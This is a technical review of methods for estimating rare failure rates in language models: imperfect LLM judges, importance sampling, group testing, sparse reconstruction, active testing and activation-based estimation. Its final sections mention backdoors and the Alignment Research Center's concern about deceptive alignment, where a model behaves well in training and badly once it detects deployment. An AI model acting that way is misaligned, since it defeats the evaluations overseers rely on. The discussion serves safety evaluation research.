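Combining several judges would help if their errors were independent. Two judges with false-flag rates of 0.1% would then both flag only one good output in a million. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges tended to fail on the same answers. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. These answers were unusually hard, since every one had already triggered the StrongREJECT judge.

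People can also recheck only the most doubtful positive verdicts. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, and 15 of those 19 were among the 18 verdicts that cited only symptoms as evidence. Rechecking just those 18 would remove 79% of the false positives with about a third as much work as rechecking all 51.

Checking flagged outputs does not reveal the failures that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not measure these, because labelling the far more numerous unflagged answers would have cost too much. In the running example, a reviewer would have to read 1.3 million unflagged outputs on average to find one missed failure. If she read 3,000 and found none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged outputs would be 0.1%, about 130 times the system's overall failure rate.

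The judge may even miss every failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their company's food-ordering assistant. In 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic pass/fail check flagged none of the conversations. The correction is useless here because there are no flags to correct. The zero-failure bound doesn't help either, because it has to be divided by h, which may be zero.

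The cause was the pass/fail check, which ignored the judge's notes and reacted only to technical failures, such as a missing response. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. An evaluator can detect such a fault by inserting known failures and seeing whether the test reports them. This may overstate how many new failures the test catches, because the known ones may be easier to recognise.

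### Importance sampling with an imperfect judge

Importance sampling doesn't remove false flags, because it reweights whatever the judge labels as a failure. Angell and colleagues define the quantity they estimate as the probability that the judge labels an output harmful. In the running example, this probability is 1,007 per million, and the average estimate equals it for any valid proposal. Comparing the estimate with direct sampling doesn't reveal these errors if both use the same judge, because both methods converge on the same wrong number.

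A single batch can still come close to the true rate. With the earlier proposal that sets each of the 17 relevant features to "yes" with probability 0.9, the judge catches about 75 failures in 500 runs and raises an average of 0.4 false flags. About two thirds of batches contain no false flags and give an estimate near 6.9 per million. They come close only because they include few ordinary situations, where most false flags occur. In nearly a quarter of batches, a false flag adds at least 7.4 per million to the estimate, more than doubling it.

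With a good proposal, people need to check only about 75 flagged outputs, instead of 14,700, for roughly the same accuracy. Without human checks, a method that learns its proposal from the judge's verdicts can end up with a very poor one. Because 99.3% of flags in ordinary runs are false, the cross-entropy method would mostly learn to produce good outputs that the judge mistakes for failures.

### Random outputs and repeated runs

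Random outputs don't bias the estimated failure rate, but they can hide which prompts fail. A prompt that fails in 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of showing no failures in five runs and a 22% chance of showing none in 150.

Suppose an evaluator draws M prompts at random and runs each K times. If q is a prompt's failure probability, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(1/M) [Var(q) + E(q(1 − q))/K].

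For a fixed total of MK runs (M prompts, K runs each), the variance of the estimated failure rate is lowest when K = 1, so an evaluator who only wants the failure rate should use a new prompt for every run if possible. Repeated runs of the same prompt help identify which prompts can cause failures.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied which prompts to run again. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then ran every prompt another 150 times. For Qwen, the share of failing answers barely rose (from 7.50% to 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share stayed at 0.63%, while the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to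 290.

For each model, they trained a classifier on the results of the five runs to predict how likely a prompt was to fail from its wording and a numerical representation of its meaning. To test the classifier fairly, they grouped prompts by intent, so it never scored a prompt after training on another with the same intent. They then ranked the prompts that had not failed in the five runs and selected the top 10% for 150 runs each. They made this selection afterwards, from results they already had.

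| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Prompts in the top 10% | 493 | 561 |
| Follow-up runs | 73,950 | 84,150 |
| Hidden failing prompts found | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Gain over random selection | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

A simple ranking of prompts by their similarity to the five most similar known failures gave gains of 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma, so failures cluster somewhat among similar prompts. But the top 10% of the ranking still missed about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failing prompts and four fifths of Gemma's. The selected prompts also fail more often than the rest, so their failure rate is higher than that of the whole benchmark.

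Some of the hidden failures may be judge errors. A false-flag rate of 0.12% for Qwen or 0.03% for Gemma would produce as many hidden failures over 150 runs even if none of these prompts failed. False flags could also explain the classifier's success if they cluster by topic, but not if they are spread evenly over the prompts.

In a human check of 200 answers, the judge caught 76% of failures, and 81% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 good answers, or 16%. The false-flag rate on the whole benchmark cannot be this high, because the judge flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's answers and 0.63% of Gemma's. Using 16% in the correction would give both models negative failure rates. The rates differ because the checked sample evidently had a much higher share of flagged answers than the whole benchmark.

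Random outputs also make it harder for an evaluator to identify a trigger by switching off one feature at a time. If the failing cells fail only half the time, a single pass over the 20 features no longer shows which ones matter. Even with six runs per feature, or 120 in total, she has about a 5% chance of mistaking an irrelevant feature for part of the trigger. The judge described above would also raise an average of about 146 false alarms before catching the first true failure.

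### Noise folding

Noise folding also affects pooled tests, because each test combines the noise from every cell it covers. In the earlier example, eight cells always fail and every other cell has a failure rate of one in 100,000. Running every cell once produces an average of 10.5 background failures, so the eight cells account for only 43% of expected failures and the signal is no longer concentrated in a few cells.

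The evaluator cannot remove the background by subtracting a fixed amount, because the number of background failures varies by about 3.2 from one pass to the next. Suppose that each pooled measurement runs every cell afresh and adds up the results with random weights of +1 and −1. The evaluator can then estimate one cell's value by multiplying each measurement by that cell's weight and averaging the products. With m measurements and an average of B background failures per pass, the variance of this estimate is about (8 + B)/m. A background of 10.5 therefore requires 2.3 times as many measurements as no background. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of outputs adds about 1,049 false failures per pass and requires 132 times as many.

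In point tests, an evaluator can usually tell the two kinds of failure apart by running the failed cell once more. More than half of the failures she finds at random will come from the background, and those cells will almost certainly pass the second time, whereas the eight failing cells will fail again.

### Group testing with noise

Group testing can tolerate wrong results if the evaluator performs more tests. Suppose that each yes/no result is independently wrong with probability ρ. A test then gives at most

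1 + ρ log₂ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of information. Since identifying the eight failing cells takes about 145 bits, reliable recovery needs at least about 157 tests if 1% of results are wrong, 273 if 10% are wrong and 520 if 20% are wrong. At 50%, the results carry no information.

A simple method needs more tests than this minimum. The halving scheme uses at most 160 tests without noise. If 10% of results are wrong, the evaluator can run each test 11 times and take the majority result. This takes at most 1,760 tests and gives her about a 95% chance of finding all eight cells.

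Noise folding is harder to handle because the error rate depends on group size. With a background failure rate of one in 100,000, half of the test space contains about five background failures per test. The result is positive 99.5% of the time even if that half contains none of the eight failing cells, so repeated halving fails at the first step.

The evaluator can instead begin with 100 groups of about 10,500 cells, for which the background causes a positive result only 10% of the time. She tests each group up to five times, discarding it after the first negative result, then searches the remaining groups by halving, using the same rule. If the eight failing cells are in different groups and the judge makes no mistakes, she finds all of them in at most about 700 tests on average, with an error probability below 0.1%.

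If false flags instead affect 0.1% of outputs, the groups can contain only about 105 cells, and the number of tests rises to about 11,400. This is still far fewer than a million, but it assumes a pooled test, which an ordinary run of a language model doesn't provide. Repeating tests also removes only errors that vary between them. If the judge mistakes the same harmless answer for a failure every time, the group containing that answer will keep testing positive.

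## Experiments that reconstruct model behaviour from few queries

Researchers have used sparse reconstruction on language models to explain a single answer and to predict a benchmark score. Both kinds of experiment measured common effects, so they provide more evidence about whether models behave simply on average than about rare failures.

### Masked versions of one input

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that measures how a model's output depends on combinations of words in its input. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" work as a pair, which methods that rate each word separately miss. The program replaces some of the words with a placeholder, runs the model and records a score. For a movie review, the score is the model's internal value for "positive". For a question, it reflects the probability the model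 assigns to its original answer.

A review of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masked versions. SPEX predicts the score of all of them from a tiny sample, on the assumption that the score has few large Walsh–Hadamard coefficients and that each belongs to a small set of words. It fixes every mask in advance:

1. Draw eight random patterns, each containing about half of the words, and combine them in all 256 possible ways to get 256 masks.
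2. Run the model on these masks and transform the scores. As in the earlier example with four features, this gives sums of coefficients, many of which contain only one large coefficient.
3. Switch a further set of words in every mask from hidden to visible or the reverse, and repeat. A coefficient changes sign if this set contains an odd number of its words, so after enough repeats the signs identify the words.
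4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search again.

The sets in step 3 come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for noisy communication channels. Here the noise is the small coefficients, which can make some of the signs wrong. The basic decoder always finds the right words if the number of those words plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

SPEX does this with three independent groups of patterns. For inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, it uses 56 versions of each mask, or 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. Inputs of 8 to 11 words take 16,128 runs, which is more than running every possible mask would take, since 11 words have only 2,048.

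Kang and colleagues used a small sentiment classifier to rate the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer the questions. They checked the reconstruction on 10,000 new random masks per input. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the score that each method predicts.

| Input | Length | R², SPEX | R², best method that rates words or sentences separately | Coefficients SPEX kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
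| Movie reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 209 |
| Movie reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| Passages with questions about numbers | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |
| Articles with questions | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

Methods that go through every pair or triple of words become too slow as the input grows, but on short inputs they do about as well as SPEX and sometimes better. For articles of 16 to 31 sentences, one of them scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67.

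In reviews of more than 1,000 words, 82 coefficients predict 71% of the variation. This is good evidence of sparsity because the test masks were new. The study also reports that the 82 coefficients are fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ of all possible coefficients, but any program that makes only 43,008 runs would return a tiny fraction. On most of the question-answering inputs, a third to a half of the variation remained unexplained, and it could come from many small coefficients or from a few large ones that the program missed.

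SPEX builds on the sparse Hadamard algorithm of Li and colleagues, which failed on every problem in the study until Kang and colleagues modified it. ProxySPEX, a successor from the same group, fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees. It takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX.

### Why the map of one input misses rare failures

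SPEX covers masked versions of one prompt, so a different prompt needs a new set of runs. Its results for a single prompt do not bound the failure rate across prompts. If an evaluator instead used the 43,008 runs on fresh prompts and saw no failures, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 0.007%.

A high R² is also weak evidence that a reconstruction captures rare events. Suppose 17 particular words raise the score by five standard deviations when all of them are visible, which happens in one out of 131,072 random masks. A reconstruction that omits this effect loses only about 0.0002 of R², and 10,000 test masks have a 7% chance of including even one such case. The limit of five words per set is another obstacle, because 93% of the 131,072 coefficients of a 17-word trigger belong to sets of more than five words.

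Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study one failure, though a very common one. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX attributed much of the error to a combination of four words (the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The same wrong answer can have different causes in different models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8% of the time, but SPEX traced its mistakes to other words, including some in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%.

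The graded score is the most promising feature for studying rare failures. An evaluator could record the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer and look for the words that raise it most. Kang and colleagues didn't try this, and the evaluator would have to specify the harmful answer beforehand.

### Benchmark scores from a few questions

In *SparseEval*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a different quantity, a model's overall benchmark score. "Sparse" here means that only a few questions, called anchors, receive any weight in the prediction, not that wrong answers are rare.

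The experiment uses the results of about 5,000 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. A small neural network learns to predict a model's full score from its answers to a set of anchor questions. The program then finds which models the network over- or underestimates, adds the question whose answers best match this pattern of errors, and drops the anchor that contributes least. It repeats this exchange ten times and trains a final network.

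On models that the network had not seen, the average error ranged across benchmarks from 1.48 to 3.31 percentage points with 20 anchors, and from 0.83 to 1.62 points with 100. By comparison, scoring a model on 100 random questions and taking the plain average gives an average error of about 3.7 points if the model's true score is 70%.

Most of this gain comes from the other models' results. With 100 randomly chosen anchors and a trained network, the errors were only slightly larger, at 0.85 to 1.86 points. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained the network without any DeepSeek models and then predicted the scores of 13 of them. The average error was 2.09 points and the largest was 4.62.

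| SparseEval error | Percentage points | Multiple of a 0.1% failure rate | Multiple of a 0.001% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark, 100 anchors | 0.83 | 8 | 830 |
| Worst benchmark, 100 anchors | 1.62 | 16 | 1,620 |
| DeepSeek models, average | 2.09 | 21 | 2,090 |
| DeepSeek models, largest | 4.62 | 46 | 4,620 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because these models often answer wrongly and estimation errors shrink when nearly every answer is right. For a failure rate of 0.1%, even a plain average over 100 random questions has a standard error of only 0.32 percentage points. That is still three times the failure rate, and an evaluator who ran no tests and guessed zero would be off by only 0.1 points. Even the full benchmarks are too small to measure a rate of 0.001%, since the largest of the six has about 14,000 questions and a model failing at that rate would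 be expected to get only 0.14 of them wrong.

### Failures that other models don't share

Any two models that give the same answers to the anchors get the same predicted score, even if they answer the remaining questions differently. The network estimates performance on those questions from how similar models did. This works well for weaknesses that many models share, such as poor algebra, but it cannot reveal a weakness that none of the 5,000 models had.

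Suppose a new model makes mistakes whenever a problem contains the fraction 2/7, as gpt-oss-20b often did on one of the arithmetic templates described earlier, while other models handle these problems normally. If one question in 1,000 contains the fraction, 100 randomly chosen anchors have a 9.5% chance of including at least one. If none do, the model passes the anchors as usual, and the prediction is the same as if it had no such weakness.

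Choosing the anchors carefully can make this worse. A question that every earlier model answered correctly doesn't help to distinguish them, so the program is unlikely to select it. Yet a mistake on that kind of question would be the clearest sign that something was wrong with the new model. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model, would raise the same problem because the results of clean models contain no trace of them. An evaluator can use other models' results to estimate the ordinary part of a new model's score, but she needs to test the new model directly to estimate the rest.

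### Active testing

Active testing also relies on another model, called the surrogate, but only to decide which of the target model's answers to label. The estimate comes from those labelled answers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) selected inputs on which the surrogate predicted a large loss for the target, then reweighted the results as in importance sampling. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. On four text-classification tasks, using up to 400 labels, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random selection. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked even for a target with 70 billion.

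Active testing failed badly in one combination, doing worse than random selection when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on movie-review sentences. The cause was wrong labels, and removing 136 sentences with a very high loss, about two thirds of them mislabelled, solved the problem. A likely explanation is that a good surrogate predicts a low loss for the target on the mislabelled sentences, so they are rarely selected. When one is selected, its loss is high because the label is wrong, and that loss also gets a large weight. Wrong labels on fewer than 1% of the pool's roughly 10,000 sentences were enough to cause the failure.

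In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reweighting failed more generally when models wrote out their answers. It did no better than random selection on all four benchmarks, because the questions that were hard for the surrogate often differed from those that were hard for the target. Their own method groups questions instead of weighting them individually. It runs the surrogate ten times on each question, sorts the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary, and labels relatively more of the target's answers in the groups with the most variation.

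This method matched the accuracy of random selection with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On one set of 3,000 academic questions, it needed 144 labels instead of 200. With 70 labels, the squared error fell by up to 28%. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, a 28% reduction would lower the standard error from 4.8 to 4.1 percentage points. An error of 4.1 points is 41 times a failure rate of 0.1% and about 4,100 times a rate of 0.001%.

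The method protects against missing a failure where the surrogate is confident. A constant in its allocation formula keeps even questions with perfectly consistent answers about 60% as likely to be selected as under random selection, apart from rounding. The constant also limits how much the method can gain. If the method's savings of 15% to 28% carried over to the running example, measuring the failure rate to within 10% would take 9.4 to 11.1 million labelled runs instead of 13.1 million.

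Evaluators also have trouble telling from a single active test whether its result is wrong. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error by resampling the observed losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. Resampling also cannot reveal a kind of failure that is absent from the sample.

Broadwater and Broadwater trained their classifier on five runs per prompt for a different purpose, to find failing prompts. They also tried it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with rarer failures. With a safety instruction in place, 309 of the 313 prompts passed all five runs, and only two of these 309 failed in another 20 runs. The classifier's 31 highest-ranked prompts included one of the two. A random choice of 31 would include at least one of them 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the ranking works for rare failures.

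### Group testing after a failure

Pooled tests work well for finding the cause of a known failure. Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, studied ordinary software that crashes on only some runs of the same input, usually because of differences in timing. In case studies of the open-source projects Npgsql, a database connector, and Kafka, a message queue, they recorded 50 failed and 50 successful runs. They then listed every event that occurred in all the failed runs and none of the successful ones. Most of these events are side effects of the real cause.

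The program then suppresses a group of suspects, for example by delaying one process or by making a function return its normal value, and reruns the software. If the crash disappears, the group contains a cause. If the crash still occurs, the program can rule out the group. It also uses the order of events to rule out suspects that it hasn't tested, which ordinary group testing cannot do.

| Software | Suspects | Rounds needed | Ordinary group testing, worst case |
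|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka application | 72 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB application | 64 | 15 | 42 |
| Microsoft network control | 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Microsoft build and test platform | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Microsoft health monitoring | 93 | 40 | 70 |

These rounds revealed both the original cause of the crash and the chain of events leading to it. In the Kafka case, finding the cause took seven rounds and finding the rest of the chain took another ten. Developers confirmed the causes in the three Microsoft programs, which had been failing for months.

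Pooling works here because one run tests all the suppressed suspects together, and suppressing one usually doesn't introduce a new cause of crashes. To keep this true, Fariha and colleagues had to assume a single root cause and exclude changes that might disturb the rest of the program.

An evaluator could use the same approach on a language model. If a 1,000-word prompt always causes a failure and three of the words are essential, the evaluator could hide groups of words, then keep halving the groups whose removal stops the failure. This would identify the three words in about 30 runs. It assumes that hiding the other words has no effect, which is less certain for a language model than for a delayed process. The approach also saves no runs when most of the words or features being tested are essential. In the running example, 17 of the 20 features are essential, so switching them off one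 at a time is better.

Random outputs increase the number of runs each round needs, as they do when the evaluator switches off single features. If the failing prompt fails on average only once in 131,072 runs, she needs about 393,000 consecutive passes to be 95% confident that a round has removed the failure.

None of these experiments used compressed sensing or group testing to discover an unknown failure of an AI system. Group testing in debugging starts only after the software has failed, and the open-source case studies began with 50 recorded failures. Collecting 50 failures by direct sampling would take about 6.6 million runs if the failure occurs once in 131,072 runs.

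## Experiments that estimate failure rates across many inputs

To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator has to sample from the whole test space instead of starting from a known failure. Researchers have tried this on school arithmetic and on very small language models, where they could check the estimates against extensive direct sampling.

### Arithmetic templates

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often three models fail on nine arithmetic templates. One template gives the ratio of sugar to water in a drink and the total number of teaspoons and cups, then asks for the number of teaspoons of sugar. It has 101,250 versions, made by combining three names, three drinks, 15 values for each side of the ratio and 50 values for a multiplier that sets the total. A formula gives the correct answer to each version, so the judge should make very few mistakes.

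The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem K times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. K was 4, 8 or 16 for Qwen and Gemini, and 8, 16 or 24 for gpt-oss-20b.

Gemini's failures on a template about fruit harvests were also concentrated on one value, with 81% occurring when the field measured 35 hectares or 35 square yards. If failures were spread evenly across values, 35 would account for 11% of them. In the two cases described earlier, an even spread would give one cup of water 7% of Qwen's failures and the fraction 2/7 3% of gpt-oss-20b's. The mistakes were also consistent. With one cup of water, Qwen often made an unnecessary conversion between cups and teaspoons. With 2/7, gpt-oss-20b calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12, and with 35,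 Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong.

For each blank in a template, Kim and colleagues calculated what share of the failures would have to move to other values for every value to have the same number. Seventeen model-template pairs had failures at the largest K. Across these pairs, the share for the most uneven blank ranged from 21% to 98%, and it was above 85% in nine of them. Names and drinks made little difference.

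Gemini's results on the fruit template are the most extreme. At the largest K, the share was 88.9% for the size of the field, which has nine possible values, and 98.3% for the number of fruits per unit of area, which has 60. These are the highest possible shares (8/9 and 59/60), so practically every failure involved the same two numbers, evidently 35 and 43.

The templates make this pattern more likely. The fruit template repeats each multiplication in 150 versions that differ only in the name, the fruit, the unit and the time between harvests, so one multiplication that the model gets wrong can produce up to 150 failing problems. Real users may not repeat a difficult calculation so often.

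### What the cross-entropy method saved

The method ran for ten rounds, each with 500 to 100,000 problems. Each round moved the probability of every value 10% of the way towards its share among the failures, so each value kept at least 35% (0.9¹⁰) of its original probability. On the fruit template, the pair 35 and 43 appears in one problem in 540. If every round contained failures, the final proposal would draw this pair about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues then applied defensive mixing, drawing 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems from the original distribution.

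The saving is the number of samples direct sampling needs divided by the number the method needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The method's count includes the samples used to learn the proposal. The table shows four pairs with 10% defensive mixing.

| Model and template | K | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
| | 8 | 0.127% | 2.75 times |
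| | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 4 | 0.150% | 3.7 times |
| | 8 | 0.090% | 6.5 times |
| | 16 | 0.061% | 16.4 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, fish lengths | 8 | 0.052% | 3.3 times |
| | 16 | 0.025% | 3.8 times |
| | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 4 | 5.5% | 1.12 times |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 0.99 times |
| | 16 | 2.6% | 1.00 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. At the largest K, the next highest saving was 17-fold, and the median across the 17 pairs was 4.6-fold. More defensive mixing reduced the 156-fold saving to 85-fold or 83-fold. On the popcorn template, Gemini's failures were too spread out for the method to help. The lowest saving in any setting was 0.95-fold, meaning the method needed slightly more samples than direct sampling.

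Savings mostly grew with K because the consistent errors that survive a majority vote are more concentrated. But voting also changes what is being measured. Gemini's failure rate on the fruit template fell from 0.87% with four answers per problem to 0.095% with 16, and neither figure is the failure rate for a user who asks once. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for single answers. They also count each vote as one sample, so at K = 16 each sample requires 16 runs.

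### How rare these failures were

"Five nines" in the study's title refers to 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but none of the measured rates was that low. At the largest K, seven of the 17 rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the other ten were higher, up to 7.2%. The lowest was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines rate.

The remaining ten of the 27 model-template pairs (three models and nine templates) had no failures at the largest K, so the cross-entropy method had no failures to learn from. These pairs may include the most reliable ones. For them, Kim and colleagues instead give an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million samples without a failure.

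This bound overstates the evidence because the samples weren't fresh runs. To save computation, Kim and colleagues stored 16 answers per problem for Qwen, 40 for gpt-oss-20b and 32 for Gemini, then drew the answers for each vote from that set at random, with replacement. At the largest K, the stored answers provide only one or two independent votes per problem, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 votes per template. With no failures, that many votes support a bound of 0.003% to 0.005%.

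Reusing answers can also inflate a failure rate. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 20% of the time and is otherwise right, a vote over 16 new answers fails 0.7% of the time. A vote over 16 answers drawn with replacement from 16 stored ones fails about 4% of the time on average, because the stored set sometimes contains unusually many wrong answers. This affects both direct sampling and the cross-entropy method, so it distorts the failure rates more than the relative efficiency of the two methods.

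Kim and colleagues checked their 99% confidence intervals by repeating each estimate with 100 sets of samples. They reported savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference rate, which they calculated from a billion resampled votes. A setting with a true coverage of 95% would pass this check about 12% of the time. More seriously, an evaluator who doesn't already know the failure rate can't perform the check, so she wouldn't know which settings to avoid.

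These templates are also small enough to test completely. Taking one 16-run vote on each of 100,000 problems requires 1.6 million runs, while the study's largest samples, of a million votes, would require 16 million fresh runs at K = 16. The method would be more useful on a template with too many versions to test, but the evaluator would first have to find some failures there.

### Rare outputs of small models

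In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This was the first work to pose low probability estimation as a problem for language models. They used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any current chatbot, and defined the rare event as the model outputting one particular token next.

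The inputs were sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently from a fixed list. There were eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, Python code fragments and English words. Most of the inputs are nonsense, but their exact probabilities are known, as importance sampling requires. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities of the target tokens. They then gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs, usually too few for direct sampling to produce the target token even once.

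Two of their methods use importance sampling. Both rely on the model's score for the target token, called its logit. Independent-token sampling uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise this score on average. If this effect is s and the token's original probability is p, the new probability is proportional to

p · exp(s/T).

Lowering T moves the proposal further from the original distribution. The method can miss combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are identical.

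Random-walk sampling applies the same formula to the whole input, with s as the actual score for the target token. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits inputs in the proportions given by the formula.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need an input that produces the target. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The Gaussian method records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the target has the highest score.

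The recombination method records the final activations for 65,536 inputs. It splits each input's activations into two parts, a component along one direction that matters for the target output and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. The estimate is the share of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations that would produce the target output. It is unbiased if the components and remainders are independent.

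Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve of the form axᶜ + b, fitted to the known probabilities of other target tokens. The table converts their average squared logarithmic errors into a typical factor by which the adjusted estimates were wrong.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 | 14 |
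| Gaussian method | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombination | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The single guess represents direct sampling, which gives an estimate of zero for nearly every target. Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still typically wrong by a factor of four to eight. Independent-token sampling became less accurate as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. An evaluator with a new model would have no known probabilities in this range to fit the curve to.

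Wu and Hilton also point out that a single harmful token would be easy to filter. The failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, is still more interested in activation methods, and its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why. Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, where the hash is a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash.

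The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it detects that it has been deployed. An evaluator might not be able to produce the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. The Center suggests estimating the chance of a catastrophic output under an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability.

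A developer could also train the model to lower this estimate. With importance sampling, that amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer finds inputs that cause failures and trains on them. An activation method might reduce failures that nobody has found.

The hash example depends on having good reason to treat the output as random. There is no such reason for a trained network, and the recombination method's independence assumption turned out to be poor. With many more samples, the method's accuracy stopped improving and remained worse than importance sampling's.

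The probabilities could also be far lower than any in these experiments. If all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences for GPT-2 Small are equally likely, a clue that is one specific sequence is 38 orders of magnitude rarer than Wu and Hilton's rarest targets.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and kinds of input to test a form of splitting. Splitting requires small random changes, which are hard to make in text because replacing one token can change its meaning completely. They changed the activations instead:

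1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the final activations, 512 numbers for each input.
2. Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Assume that each then independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.
3. Take 2,000 of the recorded sets and score each by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. Keep the 40% with the highest scores.
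4. Copy the survivors and make 900 random moves with each copy, using the assumed distribution and rejecting any move that takes the score below the cutoff.
5. Repeat the selection and the moves until the cutoff reaches zero, where the target token wins, and multiply the surviving shares.

Estimating a probability of one in ten million takes about 18 rounds, since 0.4¹⁸ is roughly that small. After step 1, only the last part of the model, which converts activations into scores, has to run.

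Parulekar and Liu also designed a scoring rule that can handle estimates of zero without a fitted curve. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The factor in front gives an error of a given size, such as a factor of ten, about the same penalty whatever the true probability. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. When α is 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and a higher α penalises underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the rule that Wu and Hilton mainly used. The table shows average penalties, where lower is better.

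| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Recombination | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

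Importance sampling, the best approach in Wu and Hilton's comparison, does worst here because it often returns zero. At α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3 for an estimate that is off by a factor of ten, but about 330 for an estimate of zero when the true probability is one in ten million. Wu and Hilton's fitted curve had replaced the zeros with a more reasonable number. The penalty for zero depends on ε, so the scores of the importance-sampling methods do too.

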